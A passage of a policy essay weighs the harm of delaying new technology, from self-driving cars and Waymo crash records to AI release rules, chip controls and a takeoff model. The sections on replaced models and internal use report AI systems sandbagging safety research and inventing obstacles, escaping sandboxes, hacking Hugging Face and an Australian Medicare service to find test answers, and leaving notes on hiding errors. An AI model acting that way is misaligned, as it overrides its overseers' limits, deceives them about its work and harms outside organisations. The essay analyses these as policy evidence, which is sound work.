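Kalra and another colleague, David Groves, then estimated the harm from delay in *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out the main comparison. In one future, companies start selling self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 percent safer than the average driver. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer, and after 40 years they cover 80 percent of the miles that Americans travel. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other future, regulators insist on near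 perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. They spread faster, covering 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term under all of them and in the short term under most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction would prevent thousands of deaths over the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

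About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. By a rough calculation, cars that are 10 percent safer and cover 5 percent of all miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90 percent safer and cover 80 percent of miles would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit of starting early therefore comes from having excellent cars in wide use sooner, not from the mediocre cars of the first few years.

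The result thus depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving in public, and on how slowly people replace the cars they own. If developers could make equally good cars with simulators and supervised test fleets, the strict policy would admit them earlier and fewer people would die under it. The model cannot show whether developers could do this. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that the model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve; users supply those figures.

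The two RAND studies are also in some tension, because the permissive policy admits cars that are 10 percent safer, but by the 2016 formula it would take about 51 billion miles to establish that advantage in the death rate. A regulator could easily admit cars that were 10 percent more dangerous instead. If those cars drove 5 percent of all miles, they would cause about 185 additional deaths a year until they improved, which is tragic but small beside the later gains. The case for early release holds even with weak testing because harm on the roads grows with use, so a mistake does less harm while few people have the cars. An AI model that could help start an epidemic is different because a single user might be enough to cause one.

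Kalra thought the right safety threshold for releasing self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend release at the first sign of an advantage, because public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND discloses that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

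### The record of driverless taxis

Companies have since supplied real figures for *h*(new). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is 82 percent fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. A rule that kept Waymo off the road until July 2026 would have caused a net 841 additional injury crashes if average drivers had covered the same miles instead. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a reduction of 55 crashes.

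Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles. A City Journal opinion piece defending the company, *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles and reports that nobody blamed Waymo for either. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance. The question about deaths that they raised in *Driving to Safety* ten years ago is still open.

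Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

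To get these results, IIHS researchers read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. They kept 22 percent of 736 crashes from all companies. A different standard would give different rates. The choice of measure seems to matter a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable ones. Raw crash counts, on the other hand, can overstate the danger. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but those records have long included very minor contact. Waymo calculates that 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

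Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, because some of those drivers are drunk or exhausted. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this complaint and adds that Waymo keeps to slower streets. Waymo's benchmark does exclude motorways and adjust for neighbourhood, but it doesn't adjust for time of day. The harm from delay depends on which drivers the cars would replace, and a driverless taxi often replaces a professional. City Journal cites figures for that comparison from a report by Open Plans, a New York advocacy group critical of robotaxis: 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo nationally and 2.15 for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo's rate is still 67 percent lower, although the two fleets drive in different cities.

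Open Plans stresses deaths and serious injuries, and finds that Waymo's rate of these is higher than that of New York's hired cars. The finding rests on three Waymo crashes, and the margins of error overlap. City Journal argues that the city defines a serious injury more narrowly for hired cars than for other traffic, and that a consistent definition would make Waymo about eight times safer. Three crashes are too few to support either conclusion, and City Journal's estimate also assumes that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for hired cars as for other traffic, which nobody has checked.

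Some harms don't appear in crash counts. Streetsblog USA (2026) points to driverless cars that pass stopped school buses, block emergency vehicles and add to traffic. The extra traffic could also cancel the safety gain. Waymo dismisses this possibility on the ground that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but that is the wrong test, because the effect depends on how much human driving its cars replace. If they replaced none, every mile they drove would add crashes, however little total traffic grew. Since their injury rate is 18 percent of the human one, they reduce crashes if more than 18 percent of their miles replace an average driver's. City Journal reports that they drive empty 42 percent of the time. If that also holds for miles, about 31 percent of their passenger miles must replace human driving to keep crashes from rising, or less if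 the replaced drivers would also have driven some miles without passengers. Most passengers would probably have taken some kind of car, so the gain is likely real but smaller than 841 crashes.

The evidence also covers only one company, Waymo. Operators do not have to report their mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. A rule that treats all driverless cars alike would therefore either withhold the benefit Waymo has demonstrated or admit companies that have not demonstrated one. New York State still requires a human driver behind the wheel, and Waymo's limited testing permit there expired in March 2026. City Journal criticizes the state for demanding certainty about safety while forbidding the driving that could provide it.

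### Restricted release for cyber defence

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear.

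Defenders repaired few of the many flaws they learned about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed. Only 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix after about seven months. At that pace, fixing the rest would take 13 years. The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and maintainers may speed up, but they are clearly short of time.

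A full ban on release would therefore have withheld the modest benefit of 217 repairs so far, some of which could have been made with other tools anyway. Anthropic could also have searched for flaws itself, since a ban on release does not cover internal deployment. The larger loss would have been the defenders' head start. If rivals were about seven months behind, attackers would have obtained similar models at about the same date with or without Glasswing, but under a ban, defenders would have repaired fewer flaws by then.

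Restricted release also created risks. It gave more organisations access that someone could steal or misuse, and a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is valuable to criminals. If there are too few maintainers, a longer restriction helps only if somebody pays for the repairs in the meantime.

### When a new model replaces an older one

A rule that delays a new AI model often leaves its predecessor in use, and the predecessor can be less safe. In one Anthropic test that used a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent. If customers had the same kinds of task and the models behaved as they did in the test, a delay would have led to about 360 more such breaches for every 1,000 tasks left with the older model.

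Both conditions are doubtful. Mythos 5.2 tends to suspect that it is being tested, so its score may make it look safer than it is. Customers might also have switched from Mythos 5 to another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, which broke out in only 3.3 percent of scenarios. A regulator that blocked the new model and steered people to Opus 5.5 would have lost almost nothing on this measure.

One of OpenAI's newer models was less dependable for safety research than an earlier one. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the company reports that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially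 no gap. Delaying GPT-6 Astra would have kept the more dependable model in use at laboratories that study safety with these models. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a few months of official testing might have missed it too.

Since a new model may be safer or more dangerous than the one it replaces, some testing is usually worth the delay. The right amount depends on how long the model will stay in service. Mythos 5.2, for example, followed Mythos 5 after five months. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will be in service for five months and has an 80 percent chance of being safer than its predecessor. A safer model reduces harm by 10 units a month, and any other model is dangerous and adds harm. In this example, testing uses up part of the five months, but longer testing catches more dangerous models and never rejects a safe one.

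| Months of testing | Dangerous models caught | Expected change in harm if a dangerous model adds 30 a month | Expected change if it adds 3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −10 | +2,960 |
| 1 | 67% | −24 | +768 |
| 2 | 80% | −20.4 | +336 |
| 4 | 90% | −7.4 | +52 |
| 5 (no release) | All | 0 | 0 |

When a dangerous model does ordinary damage, one month of testing is best, and four months are worse than no testing. When it does a hundred times as much damage, every additional month helps, and the best policy is never to release the model. People who disagree about how long a review should last therefore often disagree about how much damage a dangerous model would do.

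### When nobody is ready to check

A shortage of assessors can also make the delay longer than the testing itself. Suppose developers submit 60 systems a year and the approved assessors can handle 40. After three years, 60 systems would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait 18 months for its turn. A model with a service life of five months would be obsolete long before then.

The European Union had a shortage of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, before selling them. The rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts, a year later. But standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow, and many member states were late in appointing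 authorities and assessment bodies. The European Commission cited these gaps when it proposed postponing the rules in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The rules for uses such as hiring are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Europe delayed the rule and let the systems go on sale. Any harm from systems that an assessment would have stopped counts toward *H*(reached). If the law had kept every high-risk system off the market until someone could assess it, the same shortage would have created a ban that legislators had not voted for, and the resulting harm would have counted toward *H*(withheld). A legislature that writes a strict rule should decide in advance whether systems can be sold or must be withheld if the checkers are late.

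More assessors would not have solved the whole problem. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite legal research finding that developers largely certify their own systems under the Act. They think it matters more that neither the Act nor any other major framework sets a number for acceptable risk or a method for showing that a system meets it. Aviation has both. A critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by flying would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers instead follow a strict, traceable process for developing the software.

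Levy and Perl think that process suits conventional code and not neural networks, whose behaviour engineers cannot check line by line. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, and that developers then use a statistical tool to put an upper bound on the real rate. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the tool came within 1 percent of the right answer. However, it varies the inputs at random, and its results do not cover deliberate attacks. It also relies on an assumption about the distribution of the network's scores that does not always hold. The method is promising for a braking system, the example Levy and Perl work through, but it is far from being able to certify a general-purpose model that strangers will try to misuse.

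### Weighing one risk against another

Regulators of health and the environment have long had to compare the harm a rule prevents with the harm it causes. In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) calls the danger a rule targets the "regulated risk" and any danger it increases an "ancillary risk". For example, stricter safety rules make nuclear power more expensive and so encourage the use of coal. A ban on asbestos may lead manufacturers to use something more dangerous. Careful screening of new drugs keeps out harmful ones but also deprives patients of what Sunstein calls "opportunity benefits". Lives lost while regulators wait for better cars are the same kind of harm as the benefits lost to drug screening, while an older, worse AI model kept in use resembles the substitute for asbestos.

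As a first approximation, Sunstein recommends the policy with the lowest total risk. Dividing responsibility among government agencies often makes this difficult. When he wrote, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for reactors and the EPA for pollution from coal, and they used different standards for when to regulate a risk. The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose could similarly overlook the risks of blocking a model. It would take the blame for a disaster involving a model it had approved, while the road deaths and software flaws that a blocked model might have prevented would appear in other departments' statistics.

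Some writers also count the cost of regulation as a danger to health, since poorer people tend to die younger. If every *x* dollars that a rule costs leads to one extra death, a rule that spends more than *x* dollars to save a life kills more people than it saves. Sunstein reports studies that support this link but notes that it is controversial. Estimates of AI's future economic gains vary enormously, and a high enough estimate would make almost any rule look deadly, so direct harms such as crashes are much better evidence.

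Sunstein also argues that regulators should consider more than the expected number of deaths. People care whether a risk is involuntary, unfairly distributed or potentially catastrophic, and whether future generations will bear it. He thinks regulators should respect such judgments when people have reflected on them. All of these concerns are reasons for strict rules on the most dangerous AI systems.

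Analysts can count injury crashes and repaired flaws, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many a rule would prevent. An official who considers only the countable harms will nearly always conclude that delay does too much harm, while one who treats catastrophe as infinitely bad will always conclude that delay is justified.

A break-even calculation avoids both mistakes. Suppose a delay causes 520,000 deaths, as in RAND's example, and the catastrophe it might prevent would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 520,000 / 8 billion, or about 1 in 15,000. Nobody has explained how self-driving taxis could kill everyone, so decisions about them should be based on road deaths. For a system that might escape human control, a reduction of 1 in 15,000 is far too small for any test to detect,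 so a legislature has to judge whether the delay would achieve it.

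## Where restricted AI development and use move

A delay achieves less if people carry on elsewhere. When a rule blocks some use of AI, part of that use stops and the rest moves, perhaps to a tool nobody has approved, to staff inside the company that built the model, to another supplier or to another country. Let *m* be the share that moves and *k* the harm per unit of use in the new place, relative to the old one. If the blocked use did 1 unit of harm before, it now does *m* × *k*, so the rule reduces harm as long as

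*m* × *k* < 1

If *k* is 5, as in the careless developer example, a ban raises risk once more than 20 percent of the restricted use moves elsewhere.

To include *H*(withheld), let *b* be the amount of harm that the blocked use prevented, on the same scale. If use that moves goes on preventing that harm and use that stops does not, the condition becomes

*m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *b* < 1

Displacement is therefore not always bad. If *b* is larger than *k*, total harm falls as more of the use moves.

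Most evidence on displacement is a count of things that moved, such as smuggled chips. To estimate *m*, we also need to know how much stopped, which is much harder to count.

### Users who turn to unapproved tools

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the ban came suddenly and in only one country, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere who kept their access.

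Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how users' activity changed between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, then subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians closed fewer "issues", which are logged bugs and requests. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something for two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices wrong answers they could not spot, but they cannot rule out that it had merely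 distracted them.

The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reached a very different result. Using data on about 8,000 users, it reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install, by users who named an employer or other organisation. These users published a release on about 2.4 percent of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not fall. The 2024 paper replaces this one, so the 50 percent figure is no longer good evidence of the ban's effect.

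Both versions report signs of evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. The rise averaged 21 points over the working week and had mostly faded by the end of it. Use of a part of the Tor anonymity network that is hard for firewalls to recognise rose by about 9 percent and stayed up all week. The study ends with that week, just before Easter, and does not cover the remaining three weeks of the ban.

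None of this evidence gives a value for *m*. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on the use of virtual private networks, and searches for them may fall either because people have found a way around a ban or because they have given up. Many employers forbid these networks on office machines. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, remained available, so programmers could switch to them without evading the ban.

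But *k* was close to 1, because the authority was worried about personal data, and an Italian who reached ChatGPT through another country gave OpenAI much the same data as before. Evasion therefore made the ban less effective but could not make it counterproductive. The ban probably achieved more through the changes OpenAI made to return to Italy than by keeping Italians off ChatGPT for a month.

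Unapproved use at work is more worrying on this measure. Around the start of 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting company information into free public tools. The survey had no comparison group of similar workplaces without such policies, so it doesn't show how much unsafe use they prevented. The reduction may have been considerable even if half the staff sometimes broke the rules.

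In a workplace, however, *k* can easily exceed 1. An employer can keep records of what staff do with an approved tool and agree data-handling terms with the supplier, but it can do neither when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal account at home. If the personal account is three times as risky as the hospital's own system, shutting that system down does net harm once more than a third of the use moves to personal accounts. If a hospital has never had its own system, banning personal accounts does not push anyone towards them, and offering a safer tool as well would give staff less reason to break the ban.

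### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only once a model is publicly released leaves a developer free to train the model, test it and use it internally. Developers often run models with fewer safeguards at these stages to find out what the models can do. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers during both training and testing.

The worst case was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. During training, on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server meant only to supply software packages, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not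 allowed. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the server in July did not know how much the activity mattered. They rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and searched for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, which made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening, and accounts differ on how it found out.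 On OpenAI's timeline, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first note, and the company told Hugging Face the next day. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face.

A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. It reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI was running both models with reduced safeguards, so even a regulator that had approved the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have examined a different version from the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

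The Medicare breach in Australia began with an ordinary research task. OpenAI had asked a model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it broke into a statistics service run by Medicare, the public health insurer. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote new files, but it did not open any patient's records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental, for internal use only and not intended for release, and that it ran without the full safeguards of a public product.

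The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, and did so through a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

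OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and came to light months later. Not all of them involved unreleased models.

| Incident in 2026 | Model | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Mainly a research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Research model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol commercial, but with reduced safeguards |
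| Medicare statistics service, June | Experimental model | Never meant for release |
| Download of 24 years of hospital data from a government website, June | Research model | Internal |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | Commercial family, during testing |
| Hidden notes about concealing errors from users | GPT-5.6 Sol | Still in development |
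| Notes telling the model to ignore its constraints | Research model | Unreleased |

In all six cases, the model misbehaved during development or testing, but OpenAI found many of these incidents by reviewing its training and evaluation records. The list therefore shows that serious harm can occur before release, but not that a given amount of internal use is more harmful than the same amount of public use, because OpenAI did not search the public's conversations with released models in the same way.

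Anthropic has also reported such incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* notes that the company said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

Problems also arise when staff use an unreleased model. *v and v takes on openai s long horizon incidents* recounts that OpenAI told one such model to post its results only on the company's Slack, while the task's written material told it to post them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model even from internal use until it could deal with the misbehaviour, according to the commentary *openai shares some alignment problems*. A company can therefore stop internal use quickly when it wants to. After the Australian breach, OpenAI also paused training and testing with software tools for its most capable models.

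Current laws only partly cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments. Its duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet the second test, but the Medicare breach would probably meet neither. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions, so it largely doesn't cover a model that its developer never offers to anyone. The Sanders–Casar bill would close this gap by covering possession, but it would require the intrusive inspections described earlier.

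The incidents of 2026 are evidence of harm at a stage that release rules don't cover. No release rule caused them, so they don't show how much use would move to that stage if a rule blocked release. Some probably would, since a developer with an expensive model it cannot sell has a strong reason to use it for its own research.

If blocking a model's public release leads the developer's staff to use it more, total harm does not necessarily rise. Suppose the public would use a new model for 100 units a month, with 1 unit of harm each, and staff would use it for 5 units, with 4 units of harm each, for a total harm of 120. If a regulator blocks release and staff use doubles, harm falls to 40. Internal use would have to be more than 20 times as harmful per unit as public use for the rule to increase harm. But this calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. A rule that doubled the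 months a powerful model spent under weak internal safeguards might make a single catastrophic escape more likely.

### Demand that moves to other suppliers

The Hugging Face intrusion also showed how quickly users can switch suppliers. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It could do this because GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

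A strict rule on American suppliers would have had the same effect, though no law was involved here. All the work that the safeguards blocked moved elsewhere, so *m* was about 1. The result was still good, because the investigators got their analysis and the attacker's data and any stolen credentials stayed on Hugging Face's own systems. In the second formula, *b* was high and *k* was low. Companies nevertheless saw having to depend on Chinese models for defence as a problem. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that frustration over the episode led more than 40 organisations to form an alliance, launched by Nvidia, to develop open security tools.

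Attackers can make the same switch, and for them *b* is zero. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

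The report does not show how many attackers would have used a leading commercial model if its safeguards had not blocked them, or how many gave up. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still find closed models worth paying for, which is weak evidence that open models are not yet full substitutes.

How well open-weight models substitute for closed ones depends on how far they trail them. In July, Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) described GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as close to the top American models, cheaper, and without the safeguards that block security work. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap can look larger or smaller on any one task. On a coding test run by Amazon, its new open-weight model Ergo passed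 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, which made it nearly eight times cheaper per task passed (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). A hospital may well prefer the more reliable model, but an attacker who can try thousands of targets and needs only a few successes may prefer the cheaper one.

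Some open-weight suppliers take precautions, but progress between model generations can outweigh them. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still 48 points above its predecessor's 33 percent.

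A ban on closed models can achieve less if open models are only months behind them. If open models trail by six months, for example, and a ban stops closed ones for two years, the public goes without a given ability for about six months, then can get it only from suppliers outside the ban for the remaining 18. This assumes that the ban doesn't slow open-weight developers. If they rely on closed models' published methods or train on their output, it would slow them too, and the public would wait longer than six months. A legislature that can bring open-weight developers under the same rule avoids much of the problem for future models, but not for those already on people's computers.

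### Chips and access across borders

Physical goods are harder to copy than model weights. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied some of the demand. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody reliably tracked where the chips went after their first sale.

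To calculate *m* from this, we would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought legally without the controls. If the number were a million, 140,000 smuggled chips would make *m* 14 percent, and the controls would have stopped most of the trade. If it were 300,000, *m* would be 47 percent. Smuggled chips also cost more and may come without the manufacturer's support, so each one probably yields less computing than a legal chip.

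For some dangers, the number of chips that get past controls matters more than the share. By the earlier calculation, a developer with 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, would pass the Sanders–Casar threshold in about 29 days. With the median estimate, it would take about two days, though a single developer is unlikely to be able to obtain and connect that many chips. Controls that stop 90 percent of chips can still greatly reduce how many models a country trains and how many people can use them, but they cannot guarantee that nobody trains a model above a fixed size.

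Restricted work can also continue without smuggling. A developer can rent chips in a third country, and a shortage gives domestic manufacturers a protected market where they can improve their own chips. Counts of smuggled chips don't include rented or domestically made ones. But a large training run is difficult to move in secret because it needs a data centre that may draw hundreds of megawatts.

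In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to a finished model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a restriction is in one respect easier to enforce than one on chips, because the model stays on the supplier's computers and the supplier can refuse a customer immediately. But the customer can also find a substitute faster. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips may wait years for equivalent ones, whereas a foreign company that loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one the same day, as Hugging Face in effect did in July. That company loses roughly the difference in quality between the two models. If the difference is small, the restriction mostly changes who supplies the customer. Resellers weaken the restriction further, since they can buy access in a permitted country and pass it on.

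### Bottlenecks

Supporters of strict rules can reasonably reply that a leaky rule can still reduce total harm, and that none of the cases above shows a restriction that raised it. Italy's ban was easy to evade, but it didn't push people to anything worse than the service they already used.

Displacement is also limited by how much spare capacity suppliers outside the rule have. Suppose a rule blocks 100 units of use that each cause 1 unit of harm, and suppliers outside the rule cause five times as much harm per unit but can take on only 15 more units. Harm then falls from 100 to 75, even if all the blocked customers want to move. If those suppliers could take on 40 units, harm would rise to 200. A government that controls an essential input can limit this capacity even when it has no authority over the suppliers.

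Advanced chips are the obvious bottleneck to regulate. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines used to make the most advanced ones, and only a few manufacturers can use those machines at scale. Inspectors can watch a handful of factories far more easily than millions of downloads. Some chips still evade controls, as the smuggling estimates show, but smugglers have to buy, hide and ship each one, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing.

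The chip bottleneck weakens with time. High prices reward anyone who finds a substitute, and chipmakers with few competitors lose a great deal of revenue under export controls, so they have the motive and the means to lobby for exceptions. Chip controls also limit the training of new models much more than the use of old ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a small group can run a finished one on a few rented machines. Chip controls would have done little to stop the attacks the National Cyber Security Centre saw this autumn, because the attackers used models that other people had already trained. A government that wants to limit such models through chip supply has to act before anyone publishes the weights.

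## National limits when a foreign rival does not stop

Chip controls slow a foreign rival. A government can also slow its own developers, but critics object that the rival will carry on. In that case, the domestic limit can raise total risk even if nothing crosses a border, because the rival keeps working while the leader waits.

The economist Li Gan quantified this possibility in several papers in autumn 2026. The main one, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a follower during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

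### Gan's takeoff model

Gan measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The leader's computing power, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the leader does with it:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × 2^(*t*/6)

The leader divides this computing power among customers, capability research (a share *x*) and safety research (a share *s*). At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Capability grows at the rate

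speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Because of the square root, four times as much computing power only doubles the speed. φ(*F*) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models are better at AI research, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

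0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05)]

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns. This knowledge reduces the hazard, λ, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as a loss of control over AI occurs if it has not occurred already:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger from a model of capability *F* in use, which continues even if the leader halts. A halt removes the second term, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The last factor reduces both terms. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

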